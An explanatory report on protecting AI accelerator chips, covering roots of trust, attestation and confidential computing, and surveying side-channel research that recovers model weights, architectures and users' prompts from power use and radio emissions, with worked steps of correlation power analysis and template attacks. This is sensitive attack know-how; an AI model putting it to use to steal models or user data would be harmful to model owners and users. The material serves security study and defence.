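# Protecting AI chips against side-channel attacks, tampering and reverse engineering

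## What is there to protect in an AI chip, and from whom?

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The term covers the graphics processing units (GPUs) in data centres, Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and the small neural units in cameras, phones and cars. These chips handle secrets such as the model, the data users send to it, and the cryptographic keys that identify the chip to other machines. Passwords, firewalls and access rules protect these secrets against attacks over a network, but they do much less against someone with physical access to the chip, who can measure its power use, record its radio emissions, disrupt it with a short voltage pulse, or open its housing and photograph the circuits.

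*Physical Security Devices for Computer Subsystems*, a 2000 survey by Weingart, separates two kinds of protection against such a person. Environmental security comes from the system's surroundings, such as guards, cameras and badge readers. Physical security is a barrier around the computing system itself, and it has to hold when the attacker is already in the room. Locking the room is not enough to protect information, because a thief can copy it and leave the original in place.

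### From the compute cores to the board

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and puts out another, and each output is a weighted sum of the inputs:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The x's are the inputs. The w's are the weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the network does its job, and b is a constant that training also sets. For inputs 2, 3 and 1, weights 0.5, −1 and 4, and b = 0, the sum is 0.5×2 + (−1)×3 + 4×1 = 2. A simple function then reshapes the result (a common one turns negative numbers into zero), and the next layer takes it as an input. Running a model mostly means repeating this multiply-and-add, billions of times for a large model. This repetition helps attackers because every weight is at some point multiplied by an input that the attacker may know or have chosen, in a circuit whose power use depends on the numbers in it.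 Correlation power analysis exploits this by looking for the weight whose predicted power use best fits the measurements.

According to NVIDIA, the Rubin GPU multiplies numbers with 896 Tensor Cores, circuits that each handle whole blocks of numbers at once. The cores sit on two dies, the pieces of silicon that carry the circuits, with 336 billion transistors between them. A fast link joins the dies inside one package, the housing that holds and connects them. The cores take their numbers from small, fast memories on the dies and from a larger cache that they share. The cache draws on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies in the same package. Rubin has up to 288 GB of HBM, enough for roughly 500 billion weights at about four bits each.

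The weights are kept in HBM inside the package because the cores need to read them quickly. HBM delivers up to 22 terabytes a second, so the cores can read all 288 GB in about 13 milliseconds. Reading the same data over PCIe, the standard link to the host processor that loads the model and hands out work, would take more than a second. An attacker who wants a data-centre model in its working form therefore has to extract it from the package or intercept it on the way in.

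The package sits on a board with its power supply, connectors and, on some models, a separate security controller. Links connect it to other GPUs, and liquid cools it. A camera or car computer fits the same functions into less space at lower cost. One chip usually holds the processor and the neural unit, and the weights are often stored in ordinary memory chips beside it, connected by exposed wiring.

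### How a chip proves what it is

An AI chip needs a part that the rest of the chip can rely on, called a root of trust. NIST, the US standards institute, describes roots of trust in its glossary as highly reliable hardware, firmware and software that perform specific, critical security functions. In an accelerator, the root of trust holds the identity keys and checks the first code that the chip runs. Every later check depends on it, so none of them can be trusted if it fails.

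NVIDIA documents little of its own version. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) used driver code, patents and intercepted messages to work out how it operates in the H100, a GPU from the older Hopper generation. When the machine starts, a controller on the board (if the board has one) and unchangeable code inside the GPU both check the firmware of a small security processor. That processor checks the firmware of the next one, and so on up the chain. The GPU's identity key is stored in fuses, tiny elements that the manufacturer sets permanently during production. Only one engine on the chip can read the key.

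The key makes attestation possible, in which the hardware signs a statement about what it is and what software it runs. ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2025), standard 19790, allows the attestation record to include fingerprints of the firmware, configuration settings and fuse values. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, from the internet standards body IETF, divides the work among an attester that produces the evidence, a verifier that appraises it, and a relying party that decides whether to trust the machine. Gu and colleagues found that the evidence on the H100 consists of 64 measurement records, which the GPU signs with a key derived from its fused secret and its firmware. The verifier checks the certificates up to NVIDIA's own, then compares the measurements with NVIDIA's reference values. Anyone who extracts a valid signing key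 can forge the whole statement and pass off a doctored machine as genuine.

Customers of a cloud provider ask for attestation to be sure that their data goes into a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-isolated region meant to keep code and data secret even from the machine's operator. CPUs had TEEs for years before GPUs did, and *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) describes Hopper as the first GPU family to support one. In Hopper's confidential computing mode, data crosses PCIe encrypted, and a firewall blocks the host from the GPU's protected memory and most of its control registers. Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading about four million register addresses from the host. With the protection on, 99.78 per cent returned zero, but 1,042 still returned other values, and NVIDIA has not published their purpose.

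The H100's design has two limits that matter for physical attacks. First, weights and inputs are unencrypted inside the package, because the cores cannot compute on encrypted numbers at a useful speed. Second, the H100 needs a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the host processor to protect a workload, so an attacker who breaks the host's TEE can also get at the GPU's work. The TEE.fail attack exploits this dependence by reading the host's memory traffic through a device placed between the memory module and its socket.

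NVIDIA assumes an attacker who can control the host, manipulate PCIe traffic and remove the GPU from its slot. It does not promise protection against one who opens the package to probe the wiring or the HBM. Gu and colleagues consider that exclusion defensible because dense, multi-layered packaging makes such an attack difficult and likely to ruin the silicon. Their argument weakens if an attacker stands to gain enough to justify the effort and the risk.

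### What an attacker may want

The first thing to protect is the model's weights. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025) cites an estimate that training models of the GPT-3 and GPT-4 class costs over $100 million, and a thief who copies the weights gets the trained model without paying for the training. A stolen model may also contain pieces of its training data, such as medical records. An attacker may instead take only the architecture (the number, type and size of the layers), which has commercial value and makes the weights easier to recover. Attackers may also target users' inputs, which pass through the same circuits. A side channel, which is a physical by-product of computation such as power use or timing, can carry traces of a private image.

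A cryptographic key is short and has a fixed length, whereas a neural network has millions or billions of weights, and Mohammadi and colleagues note that these may leak differently from layer to layer. This makes stealing a complete network laborious. But a stolen copy often still works when many of its weights are slightly wrong, whereas a key is useless if even one bit is wrong.

Keys are often a better target than the model itself. A device that stores its model in encrypted form must also be able to decrypt it, so an attacker who extracts a few bytes of key can decrypt gigabytes of model. Semiconductor Engineering's *what makes a chip tamper proof* adds that a device may hold nothing of value itself but give an attacker access to a network that does.

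Competitors and counterfeiters want the chip's design. A list of its logic gates and their connections helps them copy it, and helps other attackers find where the keys are.

The remaining motive is to disable a chip's restrictions on its own use, rather than to steal anything. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) discusses chips that would enforce such restrictions, for instance by running a model only under a valid licence, or by limiting the bandwidth between GPUs so that a buyer cannot join many of them into a supercomputer. Governments have an interest in this because export controls on whole chips also block legitimate uses. These are mostly proposals, and experts disagree about whether they would work. If they came into use, the attacker would be the chip's lawful owner.

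### From listening to cutting

An attacker can observe a chip, disturb it to cause errors they can exploit, probe its internal wires, or dissect it to learn its structure. The attacker's options depend mainly on how close they can get to the chip.

| Access | What becomes possible | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A program on the same machine | Timing the victim's work, watching shared caches, reading power sensors | No physical contact |
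| An antenna nearby | Recording radio emissions | Non-invasive |
| Hands on the board | Measuring supply current, tapping memory and PCIe lines, disturbing voltage or clock | Non-invasive |
| An opened package | Imaging the die, disturbing it with light, measuring emissions at close range | Semi-invasive |
| A die cut into or stripped | Touching internal wires, rerouting them, photographing layer after layer | Invasive |

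The classes in the last column go back to smartcard research. In 2001 specialists recognised only two: non-invasive attacks, which leave the package intact, and invasive attacks, which remove it and break through the passivation, the hard coating over the circuits, to reach the wires. Skorobogatov saw a large gap between the two and, in *Semi-Invasive Attacks*, named a third class to fill it. A semi-invasive attack opens the package but leaves the coating intact, because it uses light, X-rays or electromagnetic fields and needs no electrical contact. It requires more preparation than a non-invasive attack, but far cheaper equipment than an invasive one, which takes hours or weeks in a specialised laboratory.

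Skorobogatov regarded non-invasive attacks as particularly dangerous because the owner may never notice the theft, and so never revoke the keys, and because others can reproduce the equipment at low cost. The table is therefore not a scale of danger.

Opening a package isn't always expensive, either. Anderson and Kuhn (1996), in *Tamper Resistance*, exposed a working smartcard processor with $30 worth of supplies from a pharmacy, and noted that people on a small budget could rent time on ion-beam machines worth millions. However, a smartcard has one small die under a blob of resin. A data-centre GPU has several dies, stacked memory and a cooling system that it cannot run without, so it is much harder to open, and experience with smartcards transfers only partly to it.

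Defenders distinguish between tamper resistance, tamper response and tamper evidence. Tamper resistance makes intrusion difficult. Weingart counted a chip's small size and complexity as a form of resistance, though one that was already weakening in 2000 as microscopes and the skills to use them spread. With tamper response, the device detects an intrusion and reacts, typically by erasing its keys. Some enclosures wrap a whole board in sensors to detect intrusions. Tamper evidence leaves a mark, such as a broken seal, and is useful only if someone inspects the device. "Tamper-proof" is a marketing term. Smith (2011) reports in *Tamper Evidence* that the engineers who build such devices treat it as an aspiration.

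Skorobogatov (2010), in *Tamper resistance and hardware security*, used a scale that IBM researchers drew up in 1991 to describe how long devices resist attack. Attackers can break a device with no special protection within minutes or hours, a smartcard within weeks or months, and bank or military equipment within years. He warned that the levels are relative because new techniques keep making old attacks cheaper.

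### Who holds the chip

Anderson and Kuhn held that the critical question is always whether an opponent can get unsupervised access to the device. Their example was a security module that banks used to check PINs. A service engineer could disable its tamper protection on one visit and take the keys on the next, but banks did not worry because they kept the modules in watched computer rooms and controlled the visits. The same module would have protected its keys poorly if an attacker could work on it unsupervised.

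The owner of a smart camera or a car computer has it at home, and can buy several, measure them for months and break a few without the manufacturer finding out. These devices also have little tamper resistance because manufacturers are under pressure to keep costs down. The review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026) finds that physical attacks on models typically require the attacker either to be near the device or to run a program on it, and an owner can do both.

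Walls and cameras help keep strangers away from a GPU in a guarded data centre. The more likely attackers already have access: another customer whose program shares the hardware, a technician, or the operator itself, which the TEE is meant to guard against. The most valuable models also need protection from states. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft by a non-profit task force, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) plan for state operations on the scale of 1,000 specialists working for years with up to $1 billion. They ask for accelerators that withstand physical attack, with protection around the cores and memory where data is unencrypted. They note that current commercial products leave physical attacks out of their threat models.

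The number of chips an attacker must break matters as well as the attacker's budget. Every unit of a camera model usually carries the same weights, so a thief needs to extract them only once and can destroy the chip in the process. An owner who wants to lift a restriction from several thousand GPUs has to alter each of them and keep it running at full speed, so weeks of laboratory work per chip would be impractical. That much work on the first chip could be worthwhile if it reveals a secret that the others share, which is why Semiconductor Engineering calls for separate keys for every unit. It could also be worthwhile if it uncovers a flaw that a cheap circuit on the board can exploit in all the rest.

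## How do power use and radio emissions reveal a model's weights?

Measuring a chip's power use or radio emissions while it runs a model can be enough to recover weights that no software interface exposes, and it does not damage the chip.

A digital circuit represents each bit by a voltage, high for one and low for zero. The circuit raises the voltage on a wire by taking charge from the power supply, and lowers it by draining that charge to ground. Current therefore flows mainly when bits change. If 20 bits change at one tick of the clock, the chip draws slightly more current than if 10 do. Changing currents also produce changing magnetic fields, so a probe held close to the chip picks up much the same information as a meter in the supply line.

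Neither instrument can separate one bit from another, because both record the sum of everything that happens at once. Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, divide a chip's power use into four parts:

P_total = P_data + P_op + P_const + P_noise

P_data depends on the numbers in the circuit and P_op depends on the operation it performs, while P_const is constant and P_noise is random. A weight's value affects P_data, but this effect is usually a very small part of the total. To find the value, an attacker compares many traces, each recording the signal during one run of the model.

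The attacker also needs a leakage model, a rule that predicts power use from a number. The simplest is the Hamming weight, the number of ones in the number's binary form. Six is 110 in binary, so its Hamming weight is 2. *CSI NN* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2019) explains why this model suits a microcontroller, a small single-chip computer. The microcontroller sets all the lines of its data bus to zero before every instruction, so the number of lines that switch equals the number of ones in the next value. A register, the small store in which a processor keeps an intermediate result, usually goes straight from one value to the next. The better model for a register is therefore the Hamming distance, the number of bits that differ between the old value and the new. Going from 7 (111) to 6 (110) changes one bit, so the Hamming distance is 1.

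### Guessing one weight at a time

A neuron's output depends on all its weights, which are far too many to guess together. Nine weights of 8 bits each have 2⁷² possible combinations, or about 5 × 10²¹. But the chip usually builds up the sum in steps, and this gives the attacker a way in. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, write the running total as

z(i+1) = w(i)x(i) + z(i), starting from z(0) = 0

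where w(i) is a weight and x(i) the input that goes with it. Each new total brings in only one new weight. An attacker who knows the previous total has 256 values to try for an 8-bit weight, and nine weights take 9 × 256 = 2,304 guesses.

Researchers often use the name correlation power analysis (CPA) even when the signal is radio emission, because the calculation is the same.

1. Run the model on many different known inputs and record a trace of each run.
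2. Choose a candidate value for the weight and calculate what z(i+1) would have been in each run.
3. Turn those totals into predicted power use with the leakage model.
4. Compare the predictions with the traces, at each moment when the chip may have been doing this step.
5. Repeat for every candidate, keep the one that fits best, use it to calculate z(i+1), and go on to the next weight.

Pearson's correlation coefficient measures the fit:

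r = Σ(h − h̄)(t − t̄) / √( Σ(h − h̄)² × Σ(t − t̄)² )

Here h is the prediction for a run, t is the measured signal, and h̄ and t̄ are their averages. The result is 1 if the two rise and fall in exact proportion and close to 0 if they are unrelated. It doesn't depend on scale, so the attacker doesn't need to know how much current one bit draws. Subtracting the averages removes P_const.

Suppose the secret weight is 3, the running total is still zero, and the attacker feeds in 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7. The products are 3, 6, 9, 15 and 21, or 11, 110, 1001, 1111 and 10101 in binary. If the signal follows the Hamming weight exactly and there is no noise, the attacker measures 2, 2, 2, 4 and 3.

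| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 5 | Input 7 | Correlation with the measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured signal | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | |
| Predicted for weight 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0.20 |
| Predicted for weight 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1.00 |
| Predicted for weight 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1.00 |

The attacker can rule out 5 but can't tell 3 from 6. Doubling a binary number just adds a zero at the end, so the number of ones stays the same. Weights of 12 and 24 would fit equally well, and more inputs of this kind would not help.

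An attacker who knows the register's earlier total can tell a weight of 3 from a weight of 6. Suppose the register holds 1, which the attacker has worked out from an earlier weight. With a weight of 3, the five inputs change the total from 1 to 4, 7, 10, 16 or 22, which changes 2, 2, 3, 2 and 4 bits. With a weight of 6, the new totals are 7, 13, 19, 31 and 43, which changes 2, 2, 2, 4 and 3 bits. If the signal follows the Hamming distance and the true weight is 3, the guess of 6 now has a correlation of only about 0.06 with the signal.

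The first weight in a sum is still hard to recover because the register starts at zero, so the Hamming distance to the first stored value equals that value's Hamming weight. When Brosch and colleagues measured a real circuit, they also found that it loaded the next input while storing the first product, and that the loading dominated the signal. They therefore attacked the following step and guessed the first two weights together, which meant testing 2¹⁶ = 65,536 pairs.

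Real signals are also noisy, so attacks need many traces. With n traces, chance produces correlations of roughly 1/√n between unrelated series, or about 0.01 for 10,000 traces. A true correlation has to stand out from this background, and halving the background takes about four times as many traces.

### From microcontrollers to parallel arithmetic

Batina and colleagues published the first well-known attack of this kind on neural networks in 2019. They chose microcontrollers, which perform multiplications one at a time, so each multiplication appears at a separate point in the trace. Their targets included an 8-bit Atmel chip whose package they had opened and a 32-bit ARM chip of a type common in small devices.

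The weights were 32-bit floating-point numbers, stored as a sign, an exponent and a fraction. To avoid testing all four billion possible values, the team first assumed that the weights lay between −5 and 5 and searched to two decimal places. The Atmel chip handles a 32-bit product as four bytes, so they could attack each byte on its own. About 1,000 traces were enough in these tests. In one case the attack returned 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89 because a wrong candidate scored higher than the right one, but an error that small hardly matters in a neural network.

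After recovering one layer, the attacker can calculate its outputs, which are the inputs to the next layer. Batina and colleagues repeated this step to recover whole networks. A network with four hidden layers of 200 neurons recognised handwritten digits with 98.16 per cent accuracy, and the reconstructed copy reached 98.15 per cent. A small image-recognition network with 8-bit arithmetic had an accuracy of 78.47 per cent, and its copy, reconstructed from around 50,000 traces, reached 78.11 per cent. These results are good, but the networks were small and ran on slow, sequential hardware, and Qaiss and colleagues dispute that the method carries over to deep networks.

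AI accelerators do many multiplications at once. Researchers often study them on FPGAs, chips whose logic the user can rewire to imitate an accelerator. The 2021 survey *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* describes two early attacks on such designs. One chained several correlation analyses together to work through a grid of multipliers. The other needed 45,000 measurements to identify the right weight with 99.99 per cent confidence. Both attacks assumed that the attacker knew how the accelerator worked. The researchers behind the grid attack confirmed their answers by comparing them with the true weights, which a real attacker could not do.

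The arrangement of the multipliers also affects how easily an attacker can recover the weights. *Power-Based Attacks on Spatial DNN Accelerators* (2021) covers designs in which each multiplier keeps its weight while the inputs move past. A conventional analysis recovered all the weights from a row of three multipliers with 20,000 power traces. A three-by-three grid resisted this analysis much better, and the researchers broke it only after measuring how the hardware behaved with known values.

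Brosch and colleagues tested how many multipliers can run in parallel before an attack that measures the whole chip's power use fails. Their FPGA design gave each multiplier its own weight but sent all of them the same input. They ran it at only 1 MHz so that successive clock cycles would not overlap in the power trace. With one multiplier, about 20,000 traces identified the right pair of weights, though its correlation was only 0.79, against 0.77 for the best wrong pair. With eight or more multipliers, wrong guesses scored higher than the right ones even after 100,000 traces. Even in a simulation without measurement noise, the limit was about 15 multipliers.

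The neighbouring multipliers share the input that the attacker uses for the predictions. Their power use rises and falls with that input, so a wrong guess can fit the combined signal better than the right one. Averaging over enough traces would remove independent noise, but it does not remove this effect. Brosch and colleagues conclude that larger arrays of this type require a local probe that picks up only a few multipliers.

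An attacker can also isolate a single weight by setting all inputs but one to zero. Gongye and colleagues attacked a highly parallel accelerator on an FPGA in 2024 and recovered weights from its first two layers, but according to Brosch and colleagues, the attack worked only in this simplified case. Attacks on commercial hardware do not always succeed. Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay, in *AI Attacks AI*, cite an attempt on Intel's Neural Compute Stick, a plug-in accelerator, in which researchers found some correlation with the weights of a very simple network but could not recover them in full.

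### BarraCUDA and Nvidia's Jetson boards

*BarraCUDA* (Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues, 2023) extracted weights from two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, which are small computers for robots, drones and cameras. Earlier physical attacks on GPUs had recovered a network's architecture but not its weights. The Jetson Nano's GPU has 128 CUDA cores, Nvidia's name for its general-purpose arithmetic units, and the Orin Nano's has 1,024.

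The attack is still possible with that many units, despite the limit of eight multipliers. One likely reason is that many of a GPU's threads, the parallel strands of its program, apply the same weights to different parts of an image. Much of the noise is then independent, and more traces can overcome it. The threads don't run at exactly the same moment each time, so the team had to line up the traces before comparing them.

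The attacker in this experiment knows the network's architecture and owns a second board of the same type. They can load a network with weights of their choice onto the second board to find out when each weight affects the signal. They must also work out the order in which the GPU adds up the products, because a prediction for the wrong partial sum is useless. The researchers could not get this order from Nvidia's software, so they reverse-engineered the program that it had generated. They removed the heatsinks and cooled the boards with a fan. On both boards they found usable signals over the chip and at components next to it.

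On the Jetson Nano, which used 16-bit floating-point weights, the team limited the search to values between −5 and 5, which left 35,330 candidates for each weight. They used up to 20 million traces to extract 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of a version of EfficientNet, a widely used image-recognition network. The weights were random rather than trained. Brosch and colleagues found little difference on their FPGA when they used weights from the first layer of a trained network, but that result may not hold for deeper layers.

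The Orin Nano's 8-bit weights posed a new problem because one of the chip's instructions multiplies four inputs by four weights and adds all the results to a running total. To predict that total, an attacker would have to guess all four weights at once, from 2³² combinations. Setting three of the four inputs to zero reduces this to 256, so the attacker needs control over the inputs unless the network's structure already leaves those positions empty. The team recovered 316 parameters from the first layer. Each weight took 300,000 traces on average and at most 3 million.

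Collecting the traces took about ten days on the Nano and one day on the Orin Nano, and aligning them took another day or two. The analysis then took five or six minutes per weight. At six minutes each, 9,564 parameters would take one machine about 40 days, but the work is easy to divide among many.

Horvath and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia, which acknowledged them and recommended that users prevent physical access. The advice is reasonable for a company that keeps its Jetson in a locked cabinet, but it does little to help a manufacturer that sells its model inside a product.

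### Kraken and the Tensor Cores

BarraCUDA did not attack the Tensor Cores, which do most of the matrix arithmetic in large models. *Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) attacked them on the Jetson Orin Nano, at a clock speed of 920 MHz instead of the 625 MHz in the earlier work. The target was a small two-layer image-processing network. Its first layer has 32 kernels, which are small grids of nine weights each that the network slides across the image. The attack recovered all 288 of these weights.

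A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps, which normally carry out the same instruction together. BarraCUDA predicted the power use of a single thread and treated everything else as noise. In *Kraken*, the prediction covers the warp. One Tensor Core instruction multiplies the same weight by 16 different inputs and writes 16 results to the registers, so the attacker adds up the predicted bit changes in all 16:

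P = HD(s₁, s₁′) + HD(s₂, s₂′) + … + HD(s₁₆, s₁₆′)

HD is the Hamming distance, and each pair s and s′ gives the contents of one register before and after the instruction. In an idealised case where N registers change at the same time and contribute equally and independently to the signal, a perfect prediction for one register has a correlation of 1/√N with the total. A perfect prediction for 16 registers has a correlation of √(16/N), which is four times higher, so the attack should need only a sixteenth as many traces.

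The published trace counts are not a clean test of this. The paper gives two averages for the warp-level attack, 300,000 and 100,000, and does not reconcile them. It contrasts them with the "millions" of traces that BarraCUDA needed, but BarraCUDA's average for 8-bit weights was also 300,000. The millions apply to its hardest 8-bit weights and to the 16-bit ones. Based on the averages, the improvement is at most a factor of three and may be nothing. However, the new target was harder to attack because it did more arithmetic in parallel and had a faster clock.

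A second technique may reduce the number of traces needed even further. As a kernel slides across an image, the network uses the same weight repeatedly with different inputs, so one trace contains several signals from that weight. Horvath and colleagues add the predictions for two or three of these moments, square the sum of the measured samples, and calculate the correlation between the two results. Cryptographers use a similar technique against masking, a defence that splits a secret into random parts. In a result for a single weight, rather than an average over the layer, the correct value ranked first after just over 10,000 traces with three signals combined.

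The probe's position mattered more than either refinement. All the GPU's active processing blocks leaked weights, but any one block did not necessarily leak all of them, so recovering the whole layer required measuring at more than one place.

The attack also relied on chosen inputs. In this network, each Tensor Core result depended on four 8-bit weights from a kernel. The researchers set three of the inputs to zero and varied the fourth, so that they had to guess only one weight at a time. They expect an attack on all four together, with ordinary inputs, to need more traces. Choosing inputs this way is harder with language models, because a user supplies text and the model turns each piece into a fixed list of numbers, which the user cannot set to zero at will.

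### Radio leakage at a distance

Horvath and colleagues extracted the 288 weights with the probe directly above the chip or very close to it. They also looked for leakage in the far field, the region farther away where radio waves have separated from their source. A common formula for the boundary of this region is 2D²/λ, where D is the size of the source and λ is the wavelength. This gives roughly 1 cm for a 2.5 cm source and a wavelength of about 12 cm. The researchers point out that the actual source may be something other than the die, which would change the boundary.

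This time the team targeted an RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card, running Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model from Meta. The card's clock produces a radio signal at 2,565 MHz, and the data in the chip slightly alters the signal's strength, much as sound does in an AM radio broadcast. With an antenna 100 cm away, through a sheet of glass, the team could still detect that the signal depended on the weights.

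That is evidence of leakage, but the researchers had much less success recovering weights at this distance. Each result the card stored depended on eight weights. They assumed they already knew the first seven and tried to find only the eighth, which had 5,106 possible values given the range of the model's weights. They tested one weight in each of three matrices, collecting 2 million traces per weight (500 repetitions for each of 4,000 inputs). The correct value ranked first in one case, fifth in another and twelfth in the third.

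A random ranking would on average have put the correct value near the middle of the list, with about 2,550 candidates ahead of it, so the signal is real. But an attacker would not know seven of the eight weights, and in two of the three cases the highest-ranked candidate was wrong. Moving the antenna to 25 cm and removing the glass gave better results with half as many traces. Horvath and colleagues call exploiting the far-field signal "not yet practical".

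### Learning the signal on another chip

Ordinary correlation analysis assumes that power use rises in proportion to the number of ones or of changed bits. An attacker who has a chip of the same type as the target can replace this assumption with measurements, in what is called a profiled or template attack. The attacker records the chip's signal while it processes known values, builds a statistical description of that signal, and uses it to interpret traces from the target. Most of the measuring can then happen before the attacker gets access to the victim's device.

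In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) used this method to recover every bit of a 32-bit floating-point weight from an ARM Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller. During profiling, they ran 500 networks with random weights and recorded 100 traces of each. They knew the input and weight in every run, so they could calculate the product and sort the traces into classes by the product's Hamming weight. They estimated the average signal at five moments for each class and the pattern of the noise for all classes together. For classes with too few traces, they extended the trend from the others.

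For the attack, they loaded a network with a fixed weight and treated that weight as unknown. Each candidate weight w predicts a class c for every input, and the template for that class gives the probability of the signal t that they actually measured. Adding the logarithms over all traces gives the candidate's score:

L(w) = Σ log p(t | c)

The attacker chooses the candidate weight with the highest score. To avoid testing every 32-bit number, the team first searched from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.0001, using only the leading bits of the product. They kept six candidates, refined them, and then compared exact values using all 32 bits.

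The attack found the exact weight in 64 per cent of trials with 38 traces, in 99 per cent with 171, and in every trial with 263 or more. The errors that persisted longest were the true weight divided by 2, 4, 16 or 256. These are the floating-point counterpart of confusing 3 with 6. Dividing by a power of two changes only the exponent, so the attack had only the few exponent bits to distinguish these values from the true weight. With the traces in their original order, it kept choosing the true weight divided by 256 until it had 446 traces.

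Such low trace counts come from favourable conditions. The researchers recovered one weight, the first in the first layer, from a chip running at about 7 MHz. The chip did each multiplication in software, which spread the calculation over many clock cycles and gave them several good moments to measure.

Fillo and colleagues also profiled and attacked the same physical board, reprogramming it in between. They have not yet tested whether their templates work on a different board, and two chips of the same model never behave identically. A thief would need the templates to work across boards, because profiling requires loading known weights, which the thief can do only on their own chip.

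## How much of a model can be stolen by watching the chip?

An attacker who wants a model's weights usually needs its architecture first, because predicting the chip's power use requires knowing which numbers it multiplies and in what order. The architecture is also the easiest part of a model to recover. Each layer takes a certain time to run and moves a certain amount of data through memory, so a signal far too blurred to show a single multiplication can still show where one layer ends and the next begins.

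### Recovering the architecture from a distance

Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, placed a magnetic sensor close to a GPU. The signal drops sharply when the GPU synchronises between two steps of a network. The team used the signal to classify each step and reconstruct the order of the layers. In 2024, researchers at North Carolina State University put a probe on top of Google's Edge TPU, a commercial accelerator for small devices. According to AlphaGalileo's *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, they recreated the model running on the chip or produced a very close substitute. Their method requires a second device with the same specifications.

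Both sensors had to be very close to the hardware. ModelSpy, which Xiao, Feng and colleagues presented in *Peering Inside the Black-Box* in 2026, works from several metres away with an antenna and receiver that fit in a backpack. It picks up radio waves that a GPU's memory clocks and voltage regulators constantly emit. The strength of these waves changes when the target network reads or writes memory, and different types of layer produce different patterns. ModelSpy filters out interference, then uses its own neural network to assign a layer type to each moment of the recording and estimate the layer's settings, such as kernel size.

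The researchers trained their network mainly on logs of memory activity, which are easier to collect than radio recordings. A profiling tool on their own computers logged 2,300 different networks and labelled every moment automatically. The researchers completed the training with radio recordings of another 260 networks. They then tested ModelSpy on 260 networks it had never seen, using five consumer graphics cards from Nvidia's RTX 30 and 40 series.

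The headline result of 97.6 per cent is the share of moments to which ModelSpy assigned the right layer type. Short layers cover only a few moments, so missing one hardly lowers the score. Xiao and colleagues also counted how many layers they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the recovered sequence into the true one. The average was 14 per cent of the sequence's length, and the figure for ResNet-101, a deep image-recognition network, was 20 per cent. ModelSpy estimated 94.0 per cent of the layer settings correctly.

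AlphaGalileo's *AI Blueprints Stolen with a Single Antenna... Countermeasures Also Proposed*, an announcement from the Korean university KAIST, mentions the 97.6 per cent alongside a range of six metres, but the antenna was normally one metre away in these tests. On the card the team used for the distance tests, accuracy was about 87 per cent at five metres and 42 per cent at seven. Walls of wood, concrete or glass made little difference, with accuracy staying at about 96 per cent.

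Unfamiliar hardware and software reduced ModelSpy's accuracy more. After training on one card, it had an average accuracy of between 85 and 92 per cent on another card of the same generation, but 70.5 per cent across generations. A version trained only on networks running in PyTorch, a common software library, reached 67 per cent on networks running in TensorFlow, its main rival. Training on both libraries solved this problem.

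A thief who recovers only a model's architecture still needs its weights, but can train new ones with suitable data. Xiao and colleagues rebuilt four networks from their radio signals and trained them on the same data as the originals, and the copies came within one percentage point of the originals' accuracy. The architecture also helps attackers make adversarial examples, which are slightly altered inputs that cause a model to make mistakes. An attacker can develop these on a substitute model and then use them on the target. In one set of tests, they fooled the target about 54 per cent of the time when the substitute had the recovered architecture, compared with 31 per cent for a mix of standard architectures.

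Large language models often run on several GPUs at once, and the GPUs' signals would overlap. Xiao and colleagues suggest using several antennas to separate the signals, but have not tested this.

To predict power use, an attacker also needs to know how the accelerator does its arithmetic, such as how many multipliers run in parallel and how many bits each number has. On an FPGA, the designer chooses both. *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (Lomet, Salvador and colleagues, 2025) recovered these settings by using some of the FPGA's own logic as a sensor for small changes in the supply voltage. If several customers share an FPGA, one of them can load such a sensor without touching the hardware.

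The team built eight versions of an accelerator for a small digit-recognition network, with four degrees of parallelism and two number formats. A classifier identified the settings with over 95 per cent accuracy from a single trace, and without error from the average of four traces. It only had to choose among the eight versions it had seen in training, so an unfamiliar design would be harder to identify.

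### Recovering what users put in and get out

Side channels can also reveal a user's data. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) held a probe against a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, while it ran Llama 3.2 1B. The model ran on the board's ordinary processor rather than an AI accelerator, but it used the same kind of arithmetic that an accelerator performs.

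A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it condenses the text so far into a list of numbers called the hidden state, h, which has 2,048 entries in this model. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W to give a score to each of the 128,256 tokens that the model knows:

z = Wh

Llama's W is public, so an attacker who can estimate h from the radio signal can calculate the scores and infer which token the model probably chose. The hidden state h also depends on the user's prompt, and the team used it to recover the prompt's general meaning.

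A classifier trained on recordings of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "depression", identified the right word 97.2 per cent of the time. Estimating the hidden state instead, and choosing from the model's full vocabulary, gave 94.3 per cent. For words not in the training recordings, the correct token was among the top 100 candidates in 67 per cent of cases, which narrows the search considerably but doesn't reveal the text itself.

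Alhalawani and colleagues tested the attack under favourable conditions. They fixed the processor's clock speed, made the model give two-token answers, and marked the right part of each recording with an electrical trigger, which a real attacker would not have.

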